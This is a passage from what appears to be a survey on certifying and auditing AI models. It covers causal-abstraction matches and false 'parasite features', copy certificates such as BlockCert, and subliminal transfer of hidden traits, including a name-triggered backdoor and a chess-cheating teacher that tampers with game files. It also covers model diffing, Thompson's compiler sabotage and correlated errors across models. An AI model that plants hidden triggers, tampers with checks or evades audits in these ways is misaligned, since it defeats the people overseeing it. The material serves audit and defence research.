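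Rotations also followed the model's progress more closely than the most flexible map did. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The rotation's accuracy rose with the model's, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

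A failed match is also hard to interpret. Among five versions of the model trained from different random seeds, one solved the task but could not be matched even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

### Several algorithms in one network

Even a correct match with a simple map may not be the only one. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons that hold a, b and c, and outputs their sum. We can convert the neurons to (a + b, b, c) and replace the base's first coordinate with the source's. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), this gives (9, 2, 3), which converts back to (7, 2, 3), and the network returns 12. The same works for every other pair of inputs.

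But we could equally convert the neurons to (b + c, a, b) and match the algorithm that adds b + c first, or use a third map to match the one that adds a + c first. All three maps are linear and give perfect matches, although the network adds the numbers in a single step. Testing more pairs would not help, because none of the matches ever fails.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found ambiguity throughout their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

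Limiting the map can sometimes settle which algorithm a network uses. Sutter and colleagues showed this with a logical task that has two natural solutions, because "(p and q) or (q and r)" always has the same value as "q and (p or r)". They trained one network to store "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer, and another to store "q" and "p or r". When the map was limited to rotations, each network perfectly matched the algorithm it was trained to use, while the other algorithm reached about 75 per cent in one network and 65 per cent in the other. With the flexible map, both algorithms matched both networks almost perfectly.

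### Parasite features

Linear maps can produce false matches too. In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so it cannot affect the output. Yet a linear map can make gender appear to control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

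To see how, let v be the activity that sets the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Let g be the extra neuron, at −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman". Both subjects are singular, so v is −1 for each. Now use v + g and v − g as the new coordinates:

| Sentence | v | g | v + g | v − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 | is |
| The woman | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | is |
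| The man, with v + g from the woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | are |
| The woman, with v + g from the man | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | is |

The swap turns "is" into "are" because the map ties the gender neuron to the activity that sets the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction relative to how far they must move along the second. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

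They found a parasite feature of this kind, from gender to verb number, in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. It would mislead nobody, because the model's ordinary output contradicts it. The danger is greater when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers and looks plausible.

Sutter and colleagues' second case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters that gets 99.1 per cent of such sums right. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and an internal variable records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the swaps worked when the map could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

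When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two directions they had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after deleting two random directions. They treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model barely relies on those directions, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also moved prompts to many points on the plane formed by the two directions and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. They could even make the separation between carry and no carry shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. The model does use whether a subject is singular or plural, and for that feature the prompts already lay in the regions that produced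 their own verbs.

### When a change of coding keeps the match

A developer may want to reuse a match after retraining a network, but the new version may encode the same concepts differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates, where an intervention always replaces a whole block. They prove that a change of encoding preserves every match built on those blocks if it recodes each block reversibly on its own and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one match, though not necessarily the one the developer wants to reuse.

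Their simplest example has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each standing for one concept. Suppose the new coding stores y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ (1 if exactly one bit is 1) and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. No fixed value of y₁ sets x₁ to 0 in every case, so a certificate that assigned the first concept to y₁ would be wrong.

The guarantee also requires someone to update the record of which block stands for which concept. In a small experiment with synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained networks and approximately preserved their effects. But the theorem doesn't test whether the original match was sound, and an allowed recoding would preserve a parasite feature as well as a real one.

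The result also helps to show that the triviality theorem depends on maps that mix blocks of neurons. If a map recodes each block separately, swapping a whole block has the same effect as copying its neurons directly, however complicated the code is. A map can change the effect of a swap only by mixing blocks, and the serial numbers in the proof mix them completely, since every coordinate identifies the whole input.

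### In defence of causal abstraction

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that loose definitions of computation make claims about what a physical system computes trivial. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of this kind, but still count a match under any map as a minimal form of implementation. Anyone who has the map can make the network return what the algorithm would return after a swap, which is real control over the network.

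They deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation not only to account for answers they have already seen, but also to predict answers to new inputs, or behaviour after further training. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, each pair either alike or different, and can judge whether the two pairs show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing relations, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A match gives little reason to expect this kind of generalization if it depends on a map that doesn't reflect how the system works.

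Geiger and colleagues also set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The extra gender neuron carries information that the model never uses, so it fails the second condition. The deletion test suggests that the supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 fails it too. The conditions therefore give a reason to reject parasite features, but an auditor needs evidence beyond the swap to apply them.

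There is some evidence that linear matches help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps needed for trivial matches are hard to learn, and that even reversible networks failed to find them. This held for one algorithm for the small equality network, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but not for the Pythia models, so an auditor can't rely on this difficulty as a safeguard.

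Limiting the map to linear functions could also hide real variables. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a non-linear code, though Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to store a causal variable this way. A map that is too simple may leave a sound network uncertified. Certifying an unsound network, which may happen if the map is too flexible, is a worse mistake, so the simpler map is preferable unless there is independent evidence of a more complicated code.

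### What should a certifier demand?

The developer should commit to the algorithm, the layer, the kind of map and the number of coordinates for each variable before starting the search. Otherwise, if a rotation fails, the developer can try more flexible maps until one succeeds, and readers won't be able to tell from the final score how much of the match is due to the map rather than the network.

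The certifier should then repeat the search for a map on networks that cannot be using the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating this as a statistical test, with controls such as networks that have random weights, are partly trained, or were trained on shuffled labels. Each control needs its own map, trained with as much effort as the original map. If the trained network were no different from 19 controls, it would have a one in twenty chance of scoring highest.

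The certifier should try to match the trained network to algorithms known to be false, such as one that sets the verb by gender. Controls with untrained networks are not enough, because a parasite feature may rely on directions that appear only with training. If the chosen kind of map makes the false algorithms match too, a match with the developer's algorithm is weak evidence. It is also useful to run the test on networks trained to carry out a known algorithm, like those in the logical task. If the test fails to match such a network to its algorithm, the test is too strict.

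The held-back swaps should contain new material as well as new combinations of old material. In the Pythia experiment, the false match showed up only with new names. The certifier should also check the network's ordinary answers, because a score based on swaps may not reflect them. Finally, the certifier should delete the matched activity to see whether performance suffers.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three precautions: assigning each variable a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these make contrived maps less likely to pass but cannot exclude them. They also do not remove the ambiguity in the three-neuron network, where each order of addition fits perfectly. A certificate for that network can therefore state that the match holds,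 but not that the network adds a + b first.

### What a perfect score leaves open

An average accuracy below 100 per cent does not show where a match fails. If 5 per cent of inputs spoil every swap they take part in and all other swaps succeed, about 90 per cent of swaps between random pairs will succeed (0.95²). The match is then perfect on the other 95 per cent of inputs, but a fault that occasionally affects every input could produce the same score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs into groups whose members can exchange values successfully, then training a classifier to assign new inputs to a group. A certifier could limit D to a group with a perfect match, but the classifier would then determine when the certificate applies, so it would become part of the trusted base.

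Like any result from a random sample, a perfect score on sampled pairs can't rule out rare failures. The number of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a million pairs can come from only a thousand inputs. If the match fails for one input in 10,000, the chance that none of the thousand reveals it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The formally proved circuits described earlier avoid this problem within their regions, because their guarantees cover every input there.

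Testing every pair of inputs from D shows nothing about how the network behaves outside D. For example, we can add a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 100) to the two-neuron network and have the network return h₁ plus this value. As long as a is at most 100 in every base and source, the new neuron stays at zero and every swap gives the right answer. But when a is 150, the network's answer is 50 too high, although the algorithm is correct for all numbers.

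Methods for finding abstractions usually assume that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) instead search for a linear map between causal models that minimises the worst error over all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. Their causal models are much simpler than a language model. The error for each distribution is still an average, so the match can fail on a rare input even when that average is small.

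## What does closeness to an opaque reference show?

A causal abstraction links a network to an algorithm that people understand. Large language models usually lack such an algorithm, so a developer who compresses or retrains a model may offer the earlier version as the reference instead. That reference is opaque because nobody can explain why it answers as it does, although anyone with the weights can run it. Its audit consists mostly of tests.

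If the learned system L provably gives the same outputs as the reference R on D, it inherits R's undiscovered faults along with its good properties. The proof rules out new faults on D, but the conclusion about L is only as strong as the audit of R.

### A fault that survives testing and proof

Suppose R gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million, and an auditor tries 10,000 random inputs. There is a 99 per cent chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong and correctly reports, with 95 per cent confidence, a fault rate below 0.03 per cent. The developer then compresses R into L and correctly proves that the two agree on every input. L therefore also gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million, or about ten a day at 10 million requests a day.

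Testing R on three million inputs would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault. More work on the link could not have revealed it, because the link was already perfect.

The auditor could also have learned as much by running L on the same 10,000 inputs and ignoring R. A link to an opaque reference saves work only when R's audit would be hard to repeat. For example, R may have served 30 million requests under careful monitoring without giving a dangerous answer. Its fault rate on such requests is below about one in ten million, and a proof that L equals R gives L the same bound from its first day in use.

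If L only approximately matches R, the guarantee for L is weaker than the guarantee for R. If R is wrong on at most a fraction q of inputs and L disagrees with R on at most a fraction p, L may be wrong on as many as q + p. If both figures come from 10,000 trials without a failure, each is 0.03 per cent, and the bound for L is 0.06 per cent. Each figure holds with 95 per cent confidence, so confidence that both hold may be as low as 90 per cent. Testing L directly would have given a tighter bound with more confidence. Both the bound and the confidence get worse if a developer compares each release only with the one before. After ten updates, with the same result each time, the bound is 0.33 per cent and the guaranteed confidence is 45 per cent.

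More testing helps against accidental faults, but someone may have planted a fault on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant faults that no feasible inspection will find, even with full access to the weights and training data. An exact copy of such a model would also contain the fault.

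### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) adapts the idea of proof-carrying code to language models with up to three billion parameters. The method treats each transformer layer as a block, produces a surrogate for each block in a simple standard format, and attaches a certificate. The certificate lists the model, the block, the test prompts and the measured errors, along with a cryptographic hash of each file that changes if anyone alters the file. A separate program checks the hashes, reruns the surrogate and confirms the measurements.

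The certificate reports three kinds of coverage:

- Activation coverage is the share of tokens (words or word fragments) for which the surrogate's output vector is within a small distance of the original's, such as 0.01.
- Path coverage is the share of tokens for which every yes-or-no choice matches, such as which earlier positions a token may attend to.
- Loss coverage is the share of the original model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes, for example by no more than 0.001, when the surrogate replaces the block. A token's loss is high if the model gave it a low probability.

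If three tokens have losses of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last one changes noticeably, loss coverage is 8/10. Andric usually counts a block as certified if its activation coverage is at least 94 per cent and its loss coverage at least 90 per cent.

In GPT-2 small, activation coverage was almost 100 per cent on two prompts, with an average error of about 0.0000002. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, average coverage ranged from 94.5 to 100 per cent across all 22 blocks. Andric then built a complete TinyLlama from surrogates, and its perplexity on ten varied prompts was within 0.00006 of the original's. The three blocks Andric tried in Llama-3.2-3B also met the thresholds.

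Each surrogate has the same architecture as the block it replaces and a copy of its weights. Andric did not simplify, prune or retrain anything, and attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between two programs that carry out the same calculation. The certificate therefore shows that the copy faithfully reproduces the original. This is useful when moving a model to new software, because the fingerprints expose altered weights and the measurements can expose conversion mistakes. It does not help explain the model, since the copied weights are as hard to interpret as the originals. Andric acknowledges that working out what they mean is a separate task.

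Andric's own tests show that a faithful copy inherits the original's faults. On a handful of arithmetic, factual and yes-or-no questions, the assembled TinyLlama always predicted the same next token as the original, including where the original was wrong. The certificate records agreement with the original separately from agreement with the intended answers. In another test, Andric gave the original TinyLlama 12 harmful requests and searched its answers for phrases such as "I cannot". By this rough measure, it refused none of them. A perfect copy would also refuse none, and it would still be certified.

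The error bounds also may not hold for other prompts, because each is only the largest error that Andric measured on the test prompts. The ten varied prompts for TinyLlama contain only 251 tokens. On one of them, which included a cluster of safety-related phrases, activation coverage in one block fell to about 91 per cent, and another prompt could give a lower figure.

Andric proved in Lean the formula given earlier for how errors build up through layers. But the theorem requires an error bound that holds for every input, and the bounds Andric supplies were measured. The theorem also requires Lipschitz constants, and the estimates for the five blocks Andric examined range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the formula allows an error of 0.002 in the first block to exceed 10¹⁰⁰ by the last, whereas the largest difference Andric observed was about 2.

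### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A new model trained on R's outputs can inherit R's faults, even if someone has checked those outputs for anything suspicious. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass between models this way. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl, an effect they called subliminal learning.

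They also offered a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A change to a teacher network's weights affects all of its outputs a little, including the numbers it produces. If a student starts from the weights the teacher had before the change, training it to reproduce those numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so it can pick up other effects of the change.

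Traits more serious than a fondness for owls can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. For women's names that the teacher had never trained on, the rate was 20.2 per cent. Random tests tend to miss conditional faults like this one, and reading the student's training data would have revealed neither the trigger nor the response.

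In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Skills can transfer as well. A student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that counted letters with 95.2 per cent accuracy improved its own accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

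The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens as well as from the text it produced. Developers often use such probabilities to train a small model to imitate a large one, because they contain more information than the text. Whether a trait transfers can depend on which of the two the student is trained on. When the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, the predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student trained on the text alone explained none.

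### Which students take on the trait?

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to retrain a model with limited computing resources. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they retrained every weight. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

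*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this. Low ranks need larger training steps, and with the step size tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. The students were trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights could all change.

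LoRA is not the only cause. Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer at high ranks by penalising large changes to the weights or by adding more training examples. Developers use such penalties to prevent side effects from retraining, but here the penalties strengthened one. Retraining every weight does not reliably prevent transfer either, since Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model retrained this way.

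Nief and colleagues' finding about context still matters to an auditor. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instruction, 97.9 per cent of its answers to questions about preferences mentioned wolves. With Qwen's usual instruction, only 0.9 per cent did, down from 8.9 per cent before training. An auditor who tested only with the usual instruction would have concluded that nothing had transferred.

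Transfer also depends heavily on the relationship between teacher and student. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that the two must share a starting point. Tang and colleagues tested this with 160-million-parameter Pythia models, whose developers released versions with different initial weights and different orders of training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in probability in those cases.

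| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control (%) | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. This is a problem for certification by reduction, because a compressed or retrained model usually starts from its reference model.

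Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain both the transfer and its limits. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they reset the student's activity along that vector to its original value, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. When they added the vectors for 16 animals directly to a model, four had no effect on its stated preferences, and those four preferences did not transfer through numbers either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

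The signal in the data is sparse. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls, and attributes about 67 per cent of the measurable preference to five tokens per sequence. Part of the signal may be how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues drew random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's, and these preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

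An auditor also can't rely on looking for the teacher's exact trait in the student, because Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a similar preference instead. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass to a student that doesn't train on the teacher's text, through the scores that a judge model gives to the student's answers, though this did not happen in every setting.

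Training on R's outputs is therefore a poor substitute for a link. The student may acquire R's faults and still differ too much from R for the audit to apply. For instance, the student that learned to count letters improved enough to show that something had transferred from its teacher, but it was still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

### Comparing the insides of two models

A developer who has audited R and then retrained it may worry about what the retraining changed. Model diffing addresses this by looking inside both versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the search for features or circuits that only one of two models has, or that the two use differently.

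The simplest method is subtraction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes running a model and its retrained version on 10,000 web texts, averaging the difference in their activity over the first few tokens, and translating that difference into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on number sequences, the top ten results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats. The researchers repeated this for 33 retrained models and gave the results to an AI agent, which identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

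Those models were unusually easy because each had trained on one narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the signal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) got better results on such mixed training data by comparing only the models' output scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it found the words whose scores had risen most, then counted which words came up most often. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, so an auditor would have no leads on the rest.

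A more elaborate tool, the crosscoder, describes both models' activity with one list of features:

base activity ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

retrained activity ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is present in the text, and bⱼ and cⱼ are the vectors that represent it in the two models. If training shrinks bⱼ to zero while cⱼ stays large, the feature appears new in the retrained model.

### False differences

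Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model with its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed, from the standard crosscoder, to exist only in the chat model were also in the base model.

The cause was a penalty that keeps the description short. For each feature, the penalty is its strength fⱼ times the sum of the lengths of bⱼ and cⱼ. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the lowest total loss may come from shrinking bⱼ to zero and leaving that part of the activity unexplained. The penalty also doesn't favour one shared feature over two separate ones. If every vector has length 1 and every feature has strength 1, a shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2, but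 each looks exclusive to its model.

Minder and colleagues largely fixed this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. The remaining chat-only features made sense for a chat model. Some responded to false statements by the user, others to personal questions or to particular kinds of harmful request.

To measure how much of the difference in behaviour the features explained, they then added features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78 per cent of the gap for the first few tokens of an answer, but 59 per cent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the activity that the crosscoder failed to describe accounted for at least as much of the gap as its features did, so a crosscoder's list of differences is far from complete.

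Some 2026 work extends the method to harder comparisons. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to narrow retraining, which standard crosscoders handle badly, and isolated the features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models, including one case of subliminal learning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers by reserving some features for each model. They found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers as expected. In a synthetic test with known differences, their version found more of them than the standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit,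 where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

Even the improved crosscoders still produce false alarms. Retraining can rotate the vector for an old feature, and the tools cannot distinguish this from a new feature. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating each apparent difference as a hypothesis. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes one way to test such hypotheses. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the two systems in plain words. A statistical test then checks that description on answers to other prompts.

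### Faults that both versions share

Better tools for finding differences would still not reveal a fault inherited unchanged from R. If both models have the same internal activity on some input, subtracting one from the other gives zero, even if their answer is dangerous. A crosscoder lists shared features but cannot mark which are harmful, and Minder and colleagues left the shared features largely unexplored.

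Model diffing is most useful when R has a strong audit and the developer wants to know what retraining may have broken. Even then, finding no difference does not show that the models are equivalent, because the tools miss some changes. TinyLlama and Andric's copy have the same weights, so a comparison would find no difference between them, yet neither would refuse the 12 harmful requests.

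## Can trust be gained without a transparent reference?

A faithful copy of an opaque system inherits its faults, so anyone who relies on the copy needs a separate reason to trust the original. Programmers have the same problem with compilers. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable made of machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Reviewers check the source and trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

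### Sabotage that leaves no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to sabotage a compiler without leaving a trace in its source code. The method works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old version to compile the new one.

Thompson first gives a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept \v as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer must first define \v as 11 in the source. Once that version is compiled, the programmer can change the source to define \v as \v, because the executable now supplies the number. Every later version inherits the 11, although it no longer appears in the source.

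An attacker can hide sabotage in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the login program and makes it accept an extra password.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new executable.
3. Compile the altered source, install the result, and delete both additions from the source.

From then on, the compiler adds the extra password to every login program and the sabotage to every new version of itself. Someone could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong. Recompiling them would not help, because the sabotaged compiler would do the recompiling.

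### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed an idea of Henry Spencer's into a test that detects this attack. The test needs the suspect executable A, its source code s, and a second compiler T from a different developer. In the simplest case, A's developers say that they made A by compiling s with a compiler that was itself built from s. The tester then takes three steps:

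1. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B's instructions will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way. But if the developers' account is true, B and the compiler that produced A both behave as s specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same source, and C matches A. If A contains Thompson's sabotage, C and A differ, because neither T nor s contains the sabotage and so C doesn't either.

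Wheeler proved from five assumptions that if C and A match, A does what s specifies. One assumption is that T translates s accurately. T can be slow or even sabotaged, as long as the sabotage doesn't affect this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to sabotage both A and T, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will choose as T. In Wheeler's trials, the widely used compiler GCC passed with Intel's compiler as T. A small compiler that carried Thompson's attack failed, and the mismatch pointed to its treatment of a login program.

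A pass means that people can find out what A does by reading s, but they still have to read it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a Microsoft compiler that quietly added usage reporting to the programs it compiled. The test would not usually detect a feature like that.

A neural network has no readable source code to check it against. The nearest equivalent is its training data and the program that trained it. A developer could repeat the training on separate equipment and compare the weights, although rounding differences between chips could prevent an exact match. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from that data and program. Reading the data would not reveal how the network behaves, since a language model can pick up another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers that model generated.

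An auditor can still compare the network's answers with those of a model from another developer. The two may word an answer differently even when both are right. When they agree, that is weaker evidence that the answer is correct the more often they make the same mistakes.

### Do AI models make different mistakes?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the fraction that both accept is

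p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both accept 1 per cent. If ρ is 0.3, both accept 3.7 per cent, and a comparison misses more than a third of each model's errors.

Language models' errors are far from independent in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option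 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

Adding models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

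Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged how pairs of sentences were related. At that correlation, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/4.13), and adding more such models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

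Even the correlation between each pair of models does not determine how often all the models in a panel fail together. Suppose there are four equally common types of question and three models. In one panel, all three models get the first type right, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In another panel, all three fail on the first type, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In both panels, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of questions in the second panel and on none in the first.

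Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured such complete failures for 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, all 67 models were wrong. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those 17 problems, but if the wrong answers differed, comparing them could still have shown that some were wrong.

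Pairing models from different families also reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues fitted probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation, so the benefit of a more independent partner can be lost if that partner is less accurate.

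An auditor can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the auditor can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. The check therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and this minimum can be close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves.

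### What voting can still do

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this kind of redundancy by comparing 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification for a missile launch system. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected under independence. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

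Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and more than two thirds of all possible groups had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

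Comparing models should work better against sabotage than against ordinary mistakes. Wheeler argues that two compiler teams may misread the same difficult passage but are very unlikely to plant the same elaborate attack by accident. Two AI developers are similarly unlikely to choose the same secret trigger phrase. To catch a backdoor this way, the user has to run both models on every request, because any request might contain the trigger. The models must also not share the source of the backdoor, as they might if both trained on the same poisoned web pages or one trained on the other's outputs.

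### Checking the answer instead of the system

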